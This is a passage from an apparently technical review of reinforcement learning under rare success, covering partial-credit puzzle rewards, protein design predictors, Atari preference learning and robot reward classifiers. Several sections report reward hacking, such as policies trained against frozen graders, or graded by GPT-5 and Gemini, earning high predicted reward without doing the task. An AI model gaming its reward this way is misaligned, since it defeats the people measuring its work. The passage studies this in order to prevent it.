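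For Sokoban, half of the reward depends on how many boxes reach their targets and half on the share of moves that are legal. The maze reward multiplies a score for connecting start and goal by a score for respecting walls. A path that reaches the goal by cutting through many walls therefore earns little, though it would still get credit for connecting start and goal if the two scores were added.

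Partial credit raised the number of FlowFree puzzles solved from 24 to 79 in 1,000 and Sokoban puzzles from 29 to 61. These gains are too large to be chance, though the model still failed on more than 90% of the puzzles. Early in training, a run without the KL penalty exploited partial credit by producing implausible images that satisfied parts of the checker, so Zhu and colleagues kept the penalty to hold the policy near its starting point.

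A program computed all these rewards by reading the grid from the frames and comparing it with stored data about the puzzle. The experiment therefore shows how to find more successes once imitation has produced a few, but it doesn't test whether a learned grader could recognise them.

### Predictors trained on poor designs

Someone has to make a new protein and measure it to establish whether it glows brightly or attaches to a virus, because no program can. Designers who can't measure every candidate train a *property predictor* on the designs they have measured, then search for new designs that the predictor scores highly. Researchers call this predictor an oracle, although its predictions are often wrong.

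Failures labelled only "wrong" can't teach a grader what to accept, but a property predictor can learn from failures because it is trained on measurements of how badly each design failed. If some dim proteins are slightly brighter than others, the predictor can learn which changes increase brightness and extend the trend to proteins brighter than any in its training data.

The trend may not continue, though. Brookes, Park and Listgarten (2019) illustrate this in *Conditioning by adaptive sampling for robust design* with an example where each design is a single number. They trained a predictor on half of the range, where the true property was mostly rising. Beyond that half, the predictor's output kept rising while the true value fell to zero. A search that only maximises the prediction will choose designs from this region.

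Their method, conditioning by adaptive sampling (CbAS), limits how far the search moves from the training data:

1. Fit a generative model, the prior, to the designs in the predictor's training set. The search model begins as a copy of it.
2. Draw a batch of designs from the search model and predict their properties.
3. Set a threshold at a high percentile of the predicted values. It may rise from round to round but never falls.
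4. Weight each design x in the batch by

   w(x) = [p_prior(x) / q(x)] · P(y ≥ threshold | x)

   where q(x) is the search model's probability of producing x, and P is the predictor's estimate of the chance that its property y reaches the threshold.
5. Refit the search model to the weighted batch and return to step 2.

Designs that meet the final target are rare, so the search moves its threshold based on the current batch, which ensures that some designs get a useful weight in every round. If it used the final target as its threshold from the start, almost every weight would be close to zero, and the estimate would need an enormous sample.

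The ratio in the weight reduces the influence of designs unlike those the predictor was trained on, because its predictions for them are less reliable. Suppose the search model has become ten times as likely as the prior to produce design A, and A's predicted chance of reaching the threshold is 90%. A's weight is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Design B is equally likely under both models and has a 30% chance, so its weight is 1 × 0.3 = 0.30. B therefore influences the next round more than three times as much as A.

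Brookes and colleagues tested CbAS on a real dataset of fluorescent proteins. They had no brightness measurements for proteins that nobody had made, so they fitted a statistical model to the whole dataset and treated its output as the truth. They then trained predictors on 5,000 proteins from the dimmest fifth, so the predictors' training data contained no bright examples.

The three methods without a prior all found proteins that scored well on the predictor but poorly on the simulated truth. CbAS found the brightest proteins, as measured by the simulated truth. Some of the predictors were ensembles of 5 or 20 networks. Disagreement among the networks is meant to indicate unreliable predictions, but using ensembles apparently didn't protect the methods without a prior.

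### Refocusing the predictor without new labels

CbAS leaves the predictor as it is. Fannjiang and Listgarten (2020), in *Autofocused oracles for model-based design*, instead retrain it as the search moves, using only the original measurements. In each round, the new predictor maximises

(1/n) · Σ_i [q(x_i) / p_0(x_i)] · ln p(y_i | x_i)

where x_i is a measured design, y_i its measured value, q the current search model and p_0 the distribution of the training designs. If the search model is 50 times as likely as p_0 to produce a certain design, that design counts 50 times in training. The predictor becomes more accurate where the search is heading, at the expense of regions it has left.

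Weighting the examples makes the effective dataset smaller. With weights w_i, the effective number of examples is (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i². Suppose 10 of 1,000 measured designs have a weight of 50 and the others 0.5. The effective number is then about 39, so a predictor trained with these weights is almost as unstable as one trained on 39 designs. Fannjiang and Listgarten reduce the problem by raising every weight to the power 0.2. The favoured designs then count 2.5 times as much as the others instead of 100 times, and the effective number rises to about 980.

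They also prove a bound on the predictor's error. If its predicted distribution differs from the true one by an average KL divergence of at most ε over the current designs, its estimated probability of success is wrong by at most √(ε/2) on average. For rare successes, ε must be very small for this bound to be useful. To guarantee an average error of at most 0.1 percentage points, ε can be no more than two millionths, and if only one design in a thousand succeeds, an error of that size is as large as the success rate.

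The main test concerns superconductors, materials that conduct electricity without resistance below a critical temperature. As in the protein test, a model fitted to the full dataset, here 21,263 materials, supplied the values treated as true. The predictor learned from simulated materials modelled on the bottom 80% of the dataset, and a new design succeeded if its true critical temperature exceeded the highest label in the training data. Random draws from the training distribution succeeded 0.0059% of the time, or about once in 17,000 attempts, so this is one of the few experiments that start with almost no successes.

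The table shows how often the designs that each predictor rated in the top fifth of a batch were successes:

| Search method | Fixed predictor | Refocused predictor |
|---|---|---|
| CbAS | 0.11% | 3.78% |
| The same method without a prior | 0.11% | 4.4% |
| Reward-weighted regression | 0.05% | 1.60% |
| CMA-ES, an evolutionary method | 0.00% | 0.01% |

CbAS with a fixed predictor did about 19 times as well as random draws, and refocusing the predictor raised this to about 640 times. Even so, only one top-rated design in 26 succeeded.

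The fixed predictor had become almost useless for ranking the designs that CbAS found with it, with a rank correlation of only 0.05 between its predictions and the truth. Refocusing raised the correlation to 0.56. But a high correlation doesn't guarantee good designs. For reward-weighted regression, refocusing lowered the correlation from 0.92 to 0.65 but made successes about 30 times as common, perhaps because the original search had stayed among ordinary materials that were easy to rank.

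The prior gave no clear advantage here, although it had been decisive for the fluorescent proteins. Both experiments used a fitted model in place of laboratory measurements. Such a model may be smoother and easier to extrapolate than nature, so gains of this size may not carry over to real materials.

### Candidates from outside the search

A method that only reweights its own samples can miss good designs it never draws. Ribeiro dos Santos and Pöhner (2026) measured this in *Risk-Sensitive Reward Composition for Conditional GFlowNets*, using an artificial version of drug design. The candidates were all 65,536 strings of eight letters from a four-letter alphabet, and a formula gave the exact reward of each. When good strings were rare, methods that reweighted visited strings found 35% to 76% of the good regions, while methods that added unvisited strings found 98.7% to 100%.

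A protein of 100 amino acids has about 10^130 possible sequences, too many for a computer to list, so useful candidates have to come from somewhere better than chance. One source is an existing dataset. *Goal-directed Generation of Discrete Structures with Conditional Generative Models* (Mollaysa, Paige and Kalousis, 2020) trains a generator on dataset examples chosen with probability proportional to their reward for the desired property. The generator can therefore learn from successful examples before it produces any itself.

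The experiments covered molecules and a simpler task, writing an arithmetic expression that evaluates to a given number, where a program can compute the reward exactly. The method got 68.2% of expressions within 3 of the target, compared with 59.6% for ordinary imitation, but the share that were exactly right was the same. The method relies on the dataset containing examples close to the goal. If every known molecule falls far short, the generator learns to imitate the best of those poor examples.

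### How often designed proteins bind

The best laboratory evidence concerns *binders*, proteins designed to attach to a chosen target. In 2023, Baker Lab's *deep learning improves protein binder design tenfold* reported that filtering designs with a structure predictor, a network that predicts a protein's shape from its sequence, had raised success rates tenfold. Success rates were still below 1% at the time, and some targets had no binder.

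Unlike the property predictors above, structure predictors learn mainly from known protein structures rather than measurements of earlier designs, so they can serve as graders even when few designs have succeeded. If a predictor is confident that a design will attach to its target in the intended position, designers treat that as a sign that the design will bind, but the predictor's confidence isn't guaranteed to track binding.

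*Predicting Experimental Success in De Novo Binder Design* (Overath et al., 2025) pools 3,766 laboratory-tested designs against 15 targets and compares how well different scores identify the binders. It measures this by *average precision*, which is calculated by ranking the designs by score, finding the share of binders among all designs ranked at or above each true binder, and averaging those shares. If the only two binders are ranked first and fourth, the average precision is (1/1 + 2/4)/2 = 0.75. A random ranking has an average precision roughly equal to the overall share of binders. The best score used the predictor's confidence at the surface where the two proteins meet, and it had 1.4 times the average precision of a commonly used alternative.

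*Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) reanalysed 3,532 of these designs, of which 391 (11%) bound. The strongest predictor in the original study, AlphaFold3, had an average precision of 0.55, and a combination of three newer predictors reached 0.66. Both scores are far above the roughly 0.11 expected by chance, but, like precision, they would be lower if binders were rarer.

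That 11% is probably well above the rate for unfiltered designs, because designers usually screen candidates by computer before ordering any. Few of the rejected candidates are tested in a laboratory, so there is little data on how many binders the filters threw away. Predictors are also weaker on some other tests. *Evaluating zero-shot prediction of protein design success by AlphaFold, ESMFold, and ProteinMPNN* examines 614 designs meant to fold into a given shape, and finds that many failures had better confidence scores than successes.

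Recent campaigns have done better than the pooled average. Shanehsazzadeh had Anthropic's Claude models run whole design campaigns, including choosing where on each target to bind. The models generated candidates with open-source tools, improved them against the combined predictor score, and delivered 30 ranked designs per target. Two laboratories tested 1,320 designs, of which 354 bound (27%), with at least one binder for 14 of the 15 targets. Among the designs ranked first, 49% bound, so the ranking still predicted binding after several rounds of optimisation against the score. For the target RBX1, 28 of 90 designs bound, compared with 9 of 245 in an earlier open competition.

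In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported designs that bound to all five targets tested. *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reported that 35 of the 322 designs bound (10.9%), below the 19% reported in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised protein generator. The targets may have differed in difficulty, and the GPT-6 designs relied on specialised models to supply the amino-acid sequences and choose which candidates to test.

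A second experiment began with antibody-like proteins that already bound their targets. GPT-6 rewrote the loops that contact the target, and 128 of 182 new versions (70%) still bound. The gap between 11% and 70% shows how much easier the task is when the designer starts from a protein known to bind.

None of these campaigns used laboratory results to train a policy by reinforcement learning. They show how useful predictors are for selecting and refining designs when roughly 10% to 25% of the tested designs work.

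### What a correct label costs

| Task | Source of the truth | Cost of checking one attempt | Reward or score used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images from prompts | People | Someone's attention for a few seconds | CLIP, a fixed learned grader |
| Puzzles on video | A program with the puzzle's data | Almost nothing | The program itself |
| Protein binders | A laboratory | Making and measuring a protein | Structure predictors |

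An experiment can need a lot of computation even when its results are easy to check. For the video puzzles, most of the computation goes into generating the attempts. A training step took a minute and a half on eight high-end processors even after Zhu and colleagues had reduced the computation by 40%. For proteins, both generating and checking designs are expensive. Shanehsazzadeh budgeted $50,000 of computing for a campaign against 14 targets, or about $120 for each of the 420 designs delivered, before any laboratory work.

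Laboratory tests can also be inconclusive. One of the original 16 targets clumped together under test conditions, so the 120 designs against it produced no usable labels, and 15 targets remained. Proteins that the laboratory couldn't produce counted as failures, whether or not they would have bound.

The effort of labelling samples limits how well anyone can check a grader. By the 3/n rule, showing that a grader's false positive rate is low enough for a pass rate of 0.1% takes about 3,300 known failures. A program could label that many puzzle videos without human effort. People would have to look at 3,300 images, which is feasible, since Neupane and colleagues collected 4,800 judgments for their comparison. Binders would require slightly more failures than the 3,141 in the data that Shanehsazzadeh reanalysed, which came from many separate projects.

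Costs also determine how often new labels can correct the grader. An image developer could pause training every day to have people label the policy's latest outputs. In the Claude campaigns, the models had to deliver all 30 designs for a target before a laboratory measured any of them, so the measurements revealed the predictor's mistakes only after the search had ended.

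## Atari games and robots: examples of success given to the grader

In a video game, unlike in protein design, an annotator can easily label the policy's latest attempts during training. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) trained policies and graders together in this way on nine Atari games, and supplied examples of success to both. The policies never received the game's score. In some of the games, such as Montezuma's Revenge, a player must make a long series of precise moves before scoring any points, so a policy that starts with random moves almost never scores.

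### Training the policy and the grader together

An expert game tester first recorded three to nine episodes of each game. Training then went as follows:

1. The policy learns to imitate the demonstrations.
2. It plays the game, and the system picks random pairs of clips from its play. Each clip lasts 25 steps, or about 1.7 seconds.
3. An annotator picks the better clip in each pair, calls the two equal, or discards the pair as impossible to compare.
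4. The grader trains on these judgments. The policy then trains on the demonstrations again, this time with rewards from the grader.
5. The policy plays 100,000 steps for the grader's rewards, the annotator judges new pairs, and the grader trains on all the judgments so far. This step repeats 500 times.

The grader gives each screen a reward. If R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards of the screens in two clips, the predicted probability that the annotator prefers the first clip is

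P(1 preferred to 2) = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

A clip that leads by 2 in total reward therefore has an 88% chance of being preferred. Training the grader minimises −ln P for the clip the annotator chose, the same loss that Razin and colleagues used for Hamiltonian cycles. A tie counts as half a vote for each clip.

Ties are a problem when success is rare. If neither clip contains any points, the annotator calls them equal. A grader that gives every screen the same reward fits these ties perfectly, but the policy learns nothing from it, much as GRPO gets no gradient from a group of attempts that all fail.

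In most runs, a program labeled the clips by comparing the points scored in each. The labels were exact, but the reward that trained the policy came from a learned grader. The full schedule had 6,800 labels, 500 of them from before the main loop, and shorter schedules had 3,400, 1,700 and 1,133. Even the full schedule covered less than 1% of the policy's play.

Ibarz and colleagues compared four setups:

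| Setup | Policy begins with | Grader trains on |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Demonstrations | No grader |
| Preferences alone | Random play | Preferences |
| Demonstrations and preferences | Demonstrations | Preferences |
| The same with automatic labels | Demonstrations | Preferences, plus pairs in which a demonstration clip beats a policy clip |

### What the demonstrations added

Policies trained with preferences alone made no progress on Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye, even with all 6,800 labels. Extra labels didn't help on Hero, another game that is hard to explore.

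Demonstrations made a large difference on these three games and on Q\*bert, where 1,133 labels with demonstrations worked better than 6,800 without. A fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single episode, was enough for a significant improvement. The demonstrations for Montezuma's Revenge amount to about 20 minutes of play, while a person would need about nine hours to give 6,800 labels. Demonstrations also help the grader indirectly, because a policy that has learned to score occasionally gives the annotator clips worth preferring.

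Automatic labels help the grader directly. The system pairs each of the 1,000 clips in the first batch with a random demonstration clip and labels the demonstration as better, which adds 1,000 labels without work by the annotator. These labels raised scores on Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. On Private Eye, the policy trained on preferences without automatic labels had performed worse than one trained by imitation alone.

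The next table compares average scores with the full schedule and automatic labels to those of the expert and of the same algorithm trained on the true game score:

| Game | Expert | Learned grader | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |

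On Montezuma's Revenge, the policy scored above zero but stayed far below the expert, even when it trained on the true score. On Enduro, demonstrations hurt performance because the expert was weak and the algorithm kept pulling the policy towards the expert's moves. Policies trained without demonstrations scored about 1,600.

Human annotators did about as well as the program on most games but clearly worse on Montezuma's Revenge, Breakout and Pong. They mislabelled 5% to 10% of pairs, which mattered little except on Montezuma's Revenge. The game doesn't deduct points for dying, but annotators also marked down clips in which the character died, and the policy became passive. In Breakout and Pong, annotators cared more about hitting the ball than scoring.

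### Freezing the grader

Ibarz and colleagues also tested what happens when the grader stops learning. They froze the finished grader from the best run on each game and used it to train a new policy from scratch. This didn't produce significantly better results on any game than training with a grader that was still learning, and the results were much worse on Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The predicted reward kept rising while the true score collapsed, because the policy had found behaviour that the grader wrongly rewarded.

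The same grader had already trained a successful policy but failed with a new one, probably because its labels came from the first policy's play. A new policy explores differently and reaches screens unlike any that the annotator judged. Timing errors make this worse. The graders' rewards matched the true score fairly well over long stretches of play, but less closely over 25 steps. If a grader gives reward slightly before the points arrive, a policy may be able to repeat the moment that triggers the reward without ever scoring.

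Continued labelling fixes such errors because the behaviour shows up in the clips as soon as it becomes common. If a policy spends 20% of its time on a trick, 36% of random pairs will include at least one clip of it. The full schedule works out to about 50 new pairs per round early in training and about five at the end, so even late in training the annotator would see the trick once or twice per round. The annotator can correct the grader without a successful clip. If the trick scores no points, it ties with a clip of aimless play, which contradicts the high reward the grader predicted.

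Even with continued labelling, scores sometimes fell for a while as the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels contained errors. But Ibarz and colleagues found lasting reward hacking only with frozen graders.

Frozen graders have caused similar problems in robotics. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 114 methods, cites a study called CriticHack. In that study, training against a frozen grader raised the success rate but also the number of failures involving the wrong object, which the success rate alone would not have shown.

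### Recognising the demonstrator instead of success

Automatic labels favoured the expert's clips regardless of how good the play was. This lowered the policy's score in Breakout, where the best strategy is to tunnel through the wall of bricks and bounce the ball around behind it. The expert never used this strategy. The damage was limited because only 1,000 of the 7,800 labels were automatic, and later preferences could outweigh them.

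A different risk with perfect demonstrations is that they may differ from the policy's attempts in some irrelevant way, and a grader can then separate the two by that difference and learn nothing about success. Ibarz and colleagues ran into a related problem when they accidentally blanked out the on-screen score slightly differently in the demonstrations and in the policy's frames. Scores fell to zero in the games that relied most on demonstrations. They attribute the drop to the policy's learning algorithm, so it isn't a clean test of the grader.

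Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) tested the shortcut directly in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*. They used generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), in which the grader learns to tell an expert's camera frames from the policy's. The reward for a frame s is −ln(1 − D(s)), where D(s) is the probability the grader assigns to the frame being the expert's. The task was to lift a red block with a simulated robot arm, and the expert frames came from 100 human demonstrations.

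A strengthened version of GAIL scored about 165 out of 200 on this task. When the researchers added two blocks that had nothing to do with the task, the score fell to about 30. The grader had memorised where the blocks started in each of the 100 demonstrations. Two further tests support this explanation:

- The grader gave the training demonstrations scores close to 1, but it scored 25 new demonstrations below 0.5, as if the policy had produced them.
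- When the policy's training episodes started from block positions taken from the demonstrations, so that the positions no longer gave the expert away, the policy did much better.

In another test, the expert's gripper had a different colour from the policy's, and performance fell again. The researchers also replaced the grader with a reward of 1 for every expert frame and 0 for every policy frame, as if the grader only recognised the demonstrator. On the simple lifting task, policies still earned about half as much as the best method, probably because their training data included the expert's frames. With the extra blocks, they learned nothing. A grader that only recognises the demonstrator can therefore seem partly useful on an easy task.

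The grader becomes more likely to take the shortcut as the policy improves. At first, the expert lifts the block and the policy doesn't, so success reliably distinguishes them. Once the policy also lifts the block, only irrelevant differences remain. One remedy is to restart each episode when the policy seems to be doing well, which keeps successes rare in its data.

The second remedy uses the first ten frames of each episode, when neither the expert nor the policy has done anything useful. If the grader can tell the two apart in these frames, it must be relying on irrelevant details. Whenever its accuracy on them reaches 50%, training pushes it to unlearn whatever it is using. With both remedies, the policy scored about 180 with the extra blocks present.

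### Classifiers trained on examples of success

Instead of a full demonstration of a task, a user can often supply something simpler, such as a few pictures of an open door. VICE trains a success classifier with these examples as positives and the states the policy visits as negatives. The classifier's estimate of the probability of success provides the reward. After each round of reinforcement learning, the system adds the policy's new states to the negatives and retrains the classifier.

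Treating every state the policy visits as a failure is nearly correct when the policy almost never succeeds. If one visited state in a thousand is a success, only 0.1% of the negative labels are wrong. More of these labels are wrong as the policy improves. If there are equal numbers of positives and negatives, and one success state makes up all of the positives and a fraction q of the states the policy visits, the best possible classifier gives that state a success probability of 1/(1 + q). This probability is 0.999 at q = 0.1% but only 0.67 at q = 50%.

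Early in training, the grader can fail to guide the policy. Suppose a robot has to travel down a long corridor, the user's examples of success all come from the far end, and the policy has only visited states near the start. The grader is a classifier, and it can separate the two sets perfectly with a sharp boundary anywhere between them. It can therefore give every visited state a probability of success close to zero, whether the state is one step from the start or twenty. The policy then gets almost the same reward for twenty steps as for one, so it learns nothing, just as it would with an exact checker, even though the grader recognises success correctly.

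Making the classifier less certain, for example by stopping its training early, produces a smoother reward, but the reward may increase in the wrong direction. In a maze, VICE rewarded positions close to the goal in a straight line, and the policy got stuck behind a wall.

### How MURAL keeps the classifier uncertain

Li, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *MURAL*, use a classifier that stays uncertain about states the policy has rarely visited. The technique is conditional normalised maximum likelihood (CNML). To find the reward for a state, it asks how easily the classifier could accept either label:

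1. Add the state to the training data as a success, refit the classifier, and record the probability p₁ that it gives to success.
2. Add the state as a failure instead, refit, and record the probability p₀ that it gives to failure.
3. Set the reward to p₁ / (p₁ + p₀).

Take the simplest case, in which the classifier learns a separate probability for each state. Suppose the policy has visited a state N times and the state appears G times among the user's examples. Adding one more success gives p₁ = (G + 1)/(N + G + 1), and adding one more failure gives p₀ = (N + 1)/(N + G + 1). The reward is therefore

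r = (G + 1) / (N + G + 2)

An ordinary classifier would simply use G/(N + G). In the corridor, the two compare like this:

| State | Visits (N) | Success examples (G) | Ordinary reward | CNML reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 998 | 0 | 0 | 0.001 |
| Further along | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Never visited | 0 | 0 | Undefined | 0.50 |
| The goal, not yet reached | 0 | 10 | 1 | 0.92 |

The ordinary classifier gives the first two states the same reward, but CNML gives the second a hundred times as much, so moving from the first to the second increases the policy's reward. But the formula counts each visit to the goal as a failure, so after 100 visits the reward there falls to 11/112, or about 0.10. MURAL limits this drop by training on equal numbers of positive and negative examples.

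In this simple case, the reward for a state that isn't among the examples depends only on how often the policy has been there, so CNML encourages novelty in every direction equally. With a neural network, which treats similar states alike, the reward also guides the policy towards the user's examples. A state that resembles them is easier to relabel as a success, so it gets a higher reward. In a task where a robot arm had to raise a ball, the reward increased towards the target height before the arm had reached it. When Li and colleagues left the user's examples out of the CNML classifier, so that it could reward only novelty, performance dropped sharply, even though a separate ordinary classifier still used the examples.

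Refitting a network twice for every state would be far too slow, so MURAL trains a starting network from which one gradient step gives roughly the same result as a full refit.

Li and colleagues tested MURAL on seven simulated tasks, including mazes, arm movements and a robotic hand. It learned faster than VICE and often reached higher final performance, and it generally did at least as well as a reward based on straight-line distance to the goal. But these classifiers took object positions as input, not camera images, so they couldn't learn to associate success with the demonstrator's lighting or gripper colour, as an image-based grader can.

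### Robot graders in 2025 and 2026

Recent systems often start from a policy that already succeeds sometimes. In *WoVR*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) train robot policies inside a world model, a video generator that predicts what the camera will show after each action. The policy gets a reward of 1 if a small classifier labels the task complete in the predicted frames.

On LIBERO-Long, which consists of simulated tasks with many steps, a base policy trained to imitate one demonstration per task succeeded 13.8% of the time. Further training raised this to 35.8%. On a real robot that folded towels, success rose from 10% to 20%, only three more successes in 30 trials. These starting rates are low but well above the zero-reward barrier. The 1,500 runs that WoVR first collects would include about 200 successes at a 13.8% success rate, but only one or two at 0.1%.

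WoVR's reward can be wrong because the classifier makes a mistake or because the world model shows a success that wouldn't happen in reality. During training, the success rate in the imagined videos kept rising while the real one lagged behind. The researchers then updated the world model with 1,000 runs by the improved policy, and the two rates moved closer together. The source of the runs mattered more than their number. On two sets of tasks, policies averaged a 77.5% success rate when the world model learned from 2,500 runs by the base policy, and 82.5% when 1,000 of the 2,500 came from the improved policy.

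Jiang and colleagues also tried a grader that scores progress from 0 to 10. It sped up early learning, but the final success rate was similar. Its training labels would hardly help a policy that always fails, because every state in a failed run gets a 0 and the intermediate scores come only from successful runs.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Granularity Contrastive Reward via Generated Episodic Guidance for Efficient Embodied RL*, generate examples of success instead. They fine-tune a video model on three to five expert clips, which then generates a new video of the task for each episode, starting from the robot's current view. The robot earns reward as its camera images come to resemble successive frames of that video. On simulated tasks where a reward for success alone gave the policy too little to learn from, adding this reward usually worked about as well as adding one designed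 by experts. Because this kind of reward measures resemblance rather than success, it could also favour irrelevant features of the expert clips. *Beyond Pixels* (2026) reports a related weakness in graders trained on large sets of robot demonstrations. These graders can misjudge a scene that looks different but means the same thing.

In the most demanding test, policies start from random movements. *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) trained a grader with 8 billion parameters to watch a robot's video, reason about what has changed and estimate progress at each step. These estimates were the only reward on 40 tasks, with no demonstrations of those tasks and no success labels. Policies reached at least 50% success on 24 of the tasks, compared with seven when GPT-5 was the grader and five when Gemini was.

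When GPT-5 or Gemini was the grader, most failed policies had learned to earn high progress scores without doing the task. SOLE-R1 usually detected that the robot was failing, but its scores were too flat or noisy for the policy to learn how to improve.

SOLE-R1 resisted reward hacking partly because its training included failures. The researchers had inserted random actions into expert demonstrations to create realistic mistakes. When they left these out and used only expert videos, some with sections played backwards, reward hacking increased substantially. The grader began to reward states that merely looked close to success, such as a gripper hovering near a handle. Liang and colleagues likewise conclude from their survey that a success classifier can reject only the kinds of failure that its negative examples cover. *RoboReward* (2026) reports a similar error by Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5,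 a model built for robotics, which gave full marks to a robot that was still holding a toy monkey above the towel where it was meant to put it. The model also gave only two out of five to a robot that had opened a drawer.

Liang and colleagues also tested 27 graders on 1,117 videos of real robots. The best graders ranked finished attempts well enough to select among them. Their step-by-step scores were less reliable, because those scores tracked how far along the attempt was more closely than whether the task's conditions held. A policy that almost never succeeds depends most on step-by-step scores, since nearly all its finished attempts are failures.

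## Easier tasks as a route past zero reward

Step-by-step scores can't help a failing policy if they depend on that policy succeeding. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) demonstrated this in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, using a small search problem on which four reinforcement learning algorithms earned no reward. The simplest of the four learned to solve the problem once the training data included easier versions of it.

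### Searching a star graph

A star graph has a central vertex with several branches, each a chain of vertices. The model gets a list of the edges, the central vertex and the vertex at the end of one branch, and must write the path between those two vertices. In a graph with three branches and three vertices per path, the answer might be 4, 2, 7. A checker tests whether the answer exactly matches the true path.

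The hard graphs have ten branches and paths of ten vertices. If the ten vertices include the centre, as in the example, the list has 90 edges. Working outwards from the centre, the model has to find the right branch among ten. Working backwards from the target is easier, because each vertex leads to only one new vertex and the model reaches the centre in nine lookups.

The policy, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model called Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, made five attempts at each graph. Its initial success rate was about 20% on three-by-three graphs (three branches, three vertices per path), and all four algorithms learned to solve those. On ten-by-ten graphs, no algorithm earned any reward in training or solved any test graph. Prakash and Buvanesh don't report pass@k for the base policy on the hard graphs, but the failed training runs give some idea of its pass rate. Each update used at least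 32 attempts, so even 100 updates without a success would put the average pass rate below about 0.1% by the 3/n rule.

### Why four algorithms failed

The simplest algorithm, Dr. GRPO, is GRPO without the division by the standard deviation. When all five attempts fail, every advantage is zero.

VinePPO divides an answer into steps and gives each step its own advantage:

A_i = V(steps 1 to i) − V(steps 1 to i − 1)

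Here V is the value of a partial answer, which VinePPO estimates by having the policy complete it three times and averaging the rewards. If all the completions fail, the advantage is 0 − 0, so the step-level reward is zero too. This can happen even when the step is very good. If a step raises the chance of finishing correctly from 0.1% to 1%, all six completions, three from before the step and three from after it, will still fail 97% of the time.

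Progress rewards use a different model, the *prover*, to complete the partial answers. The standard prover, which takes the best of four attempts by the base policy, also never succeeded. Prakash and Buvanesh therefore tried two stronger models as provers, one trained on five-by-five graphs and the other on a mix of five-by-five and ten-by-ten graphs. These gave nonzero advantages for about 50% and 60% of steps, respectively, but the policy still solved nothing, and its answers often degenerated into repeated characters or words. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the provers behaved too differently from the policy. A step that helps a capable prover may be useless to a policy that can't continue from it. The exact checker couldn't correct the policy because every attempt failed.

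The fourth algorithm trains the policy to succeed at least once in N attempts, with N = 8 here. If f is the probability of failure, the weights are

success: N · f^(N−1) / (1 − f^N)

failure: N · (1 − f^(N−1)) / (1 − f^N)

As f approaches 1, the weight on a success grows without limit, but there are no successes to receive it. The weight on a failure stays between 7 and 8, so training only makes the sampled answers less likely. Prakash and Buvanesh limited the weights to 3, but the model's answers still degenerated, even on five-by-five graphs that Dr. GRPO could learn. A stronger KL penalty kept training stable, but the model still did not learn to solve them. A nonzero gradient is not enough for learning if it carries no information about success.

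### Which easier graphs helped

Prakash and Buvanesh then trained with Dr. GRPO on equal shares of hard graphs and one or more kinds of easier graph:

| Easier graphs added | Final training reward | Hard graphs |
|---|---|---|
| Five branches, five vertices per path | – | Learned |
| Two branches, five vertices per path | About 0.5 | Not learned |
| Five branches, two vertices per path | About 0.5 | Not learned |
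| All three kinds | 1.0 | Learned |

A reward of 0.5 means the model solved the easy half of the training data and none of the hard half. With two-branch graphs, it often tried only two branches before answering. With two-vertex paths, it learned to look up an edge and showed no sign of backtracking when a branch was wrong. If the vertex count again includes the centre, the answer for a two-vertex path is just the two vertices named in the question.

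Prakash and Buvanesh recommend mixing in all the easier tasks available, since it is hard to know in advance which will help. But their successful mixture included the five-by-five graphs, which were enough on their own. The result therefore shows that the other easy graphs did no lasting harm here, although easy problems can crowd out hard ones in other settings.

Including easier problems in training doesn't always make harder ones solvable. In *Decomposing Elements of Problem Solving*, Qin, Park and colleagues (2025) used GRPO with an exact checker on MATH, whose problems range from easy to hard. They counted a problem as solvable if a model got it right at least once in 64 attempts. In their matched comparison, training made only two new problems solvable in a sample of the training set and none in the test set. It mostly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve.

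### How far out of reach the hard graphs were

The model that later served as a prover was trained only on five-by-five graphs, yet it solved about 65% of the ten-by-ten graphs. The search procedure it had learned mostly carried over to graphs it had never practised on. Training on easier graphs therefore made most of the hard ones solvable, even though sampling from the base policy almost never solved them.

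Training on easier tasks can raise the success rate on hard ones by making each step more reliable. Suppose a solution takes nine lookups and the model gets each one right half the time, so it succeeds 0.2% of the time. If training on smaller graphs raises the accuracy of each lookup to 95%, the success rate becomes 63%. Once a policy solves 65% of the hard graphs, about 88% of groups of five contain both successes and failures, so ordinary GRPO can train on those graphs directly.

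This makes the experiment good evidence about tasks that need more steps of a familiar kind, but much weaker evidence about hard problems that require an idea missing from all the easier ones. Prakash and Buvanesh tested one task and one model, and they leave open whether the remedy works for mathematics or code.

### Partial credit first, full marks later

In programming, a developer can make the goal easier without changing the task by rewarding programs that pass some of the tests. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) tried this in *RL Grokking Recipe* on DELTA, a collection of artificial programming problems. Their main experiment used puzzles based on Manufactoria, a 2010 game about sorting robots by the coloured tape they carry. A solution is a short program that removes colours from the front of the tape, adds colours to the end, and accepts or rejects the robot. The researchers invented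 the programming language, so the model couldn't have seen it in pretraining.

In HAS puzzles, the program must accept tapes that contain a given sequence of colours. The base policy, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts each. On the 100 test puzzles, that would be 12,800 failures, which puts the average pass rate below about 0.02%.

GRPO made no progress when it rewarded only programs that passed every test. Training in two phases worked:

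| Stage | Reward | Length | Programs passing every test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | Share of tests passed | About 100 steps | Below 0.01% |
| Exploration | 1 for passing every test, otherwise 0 | About 450 steps | Below 1% |
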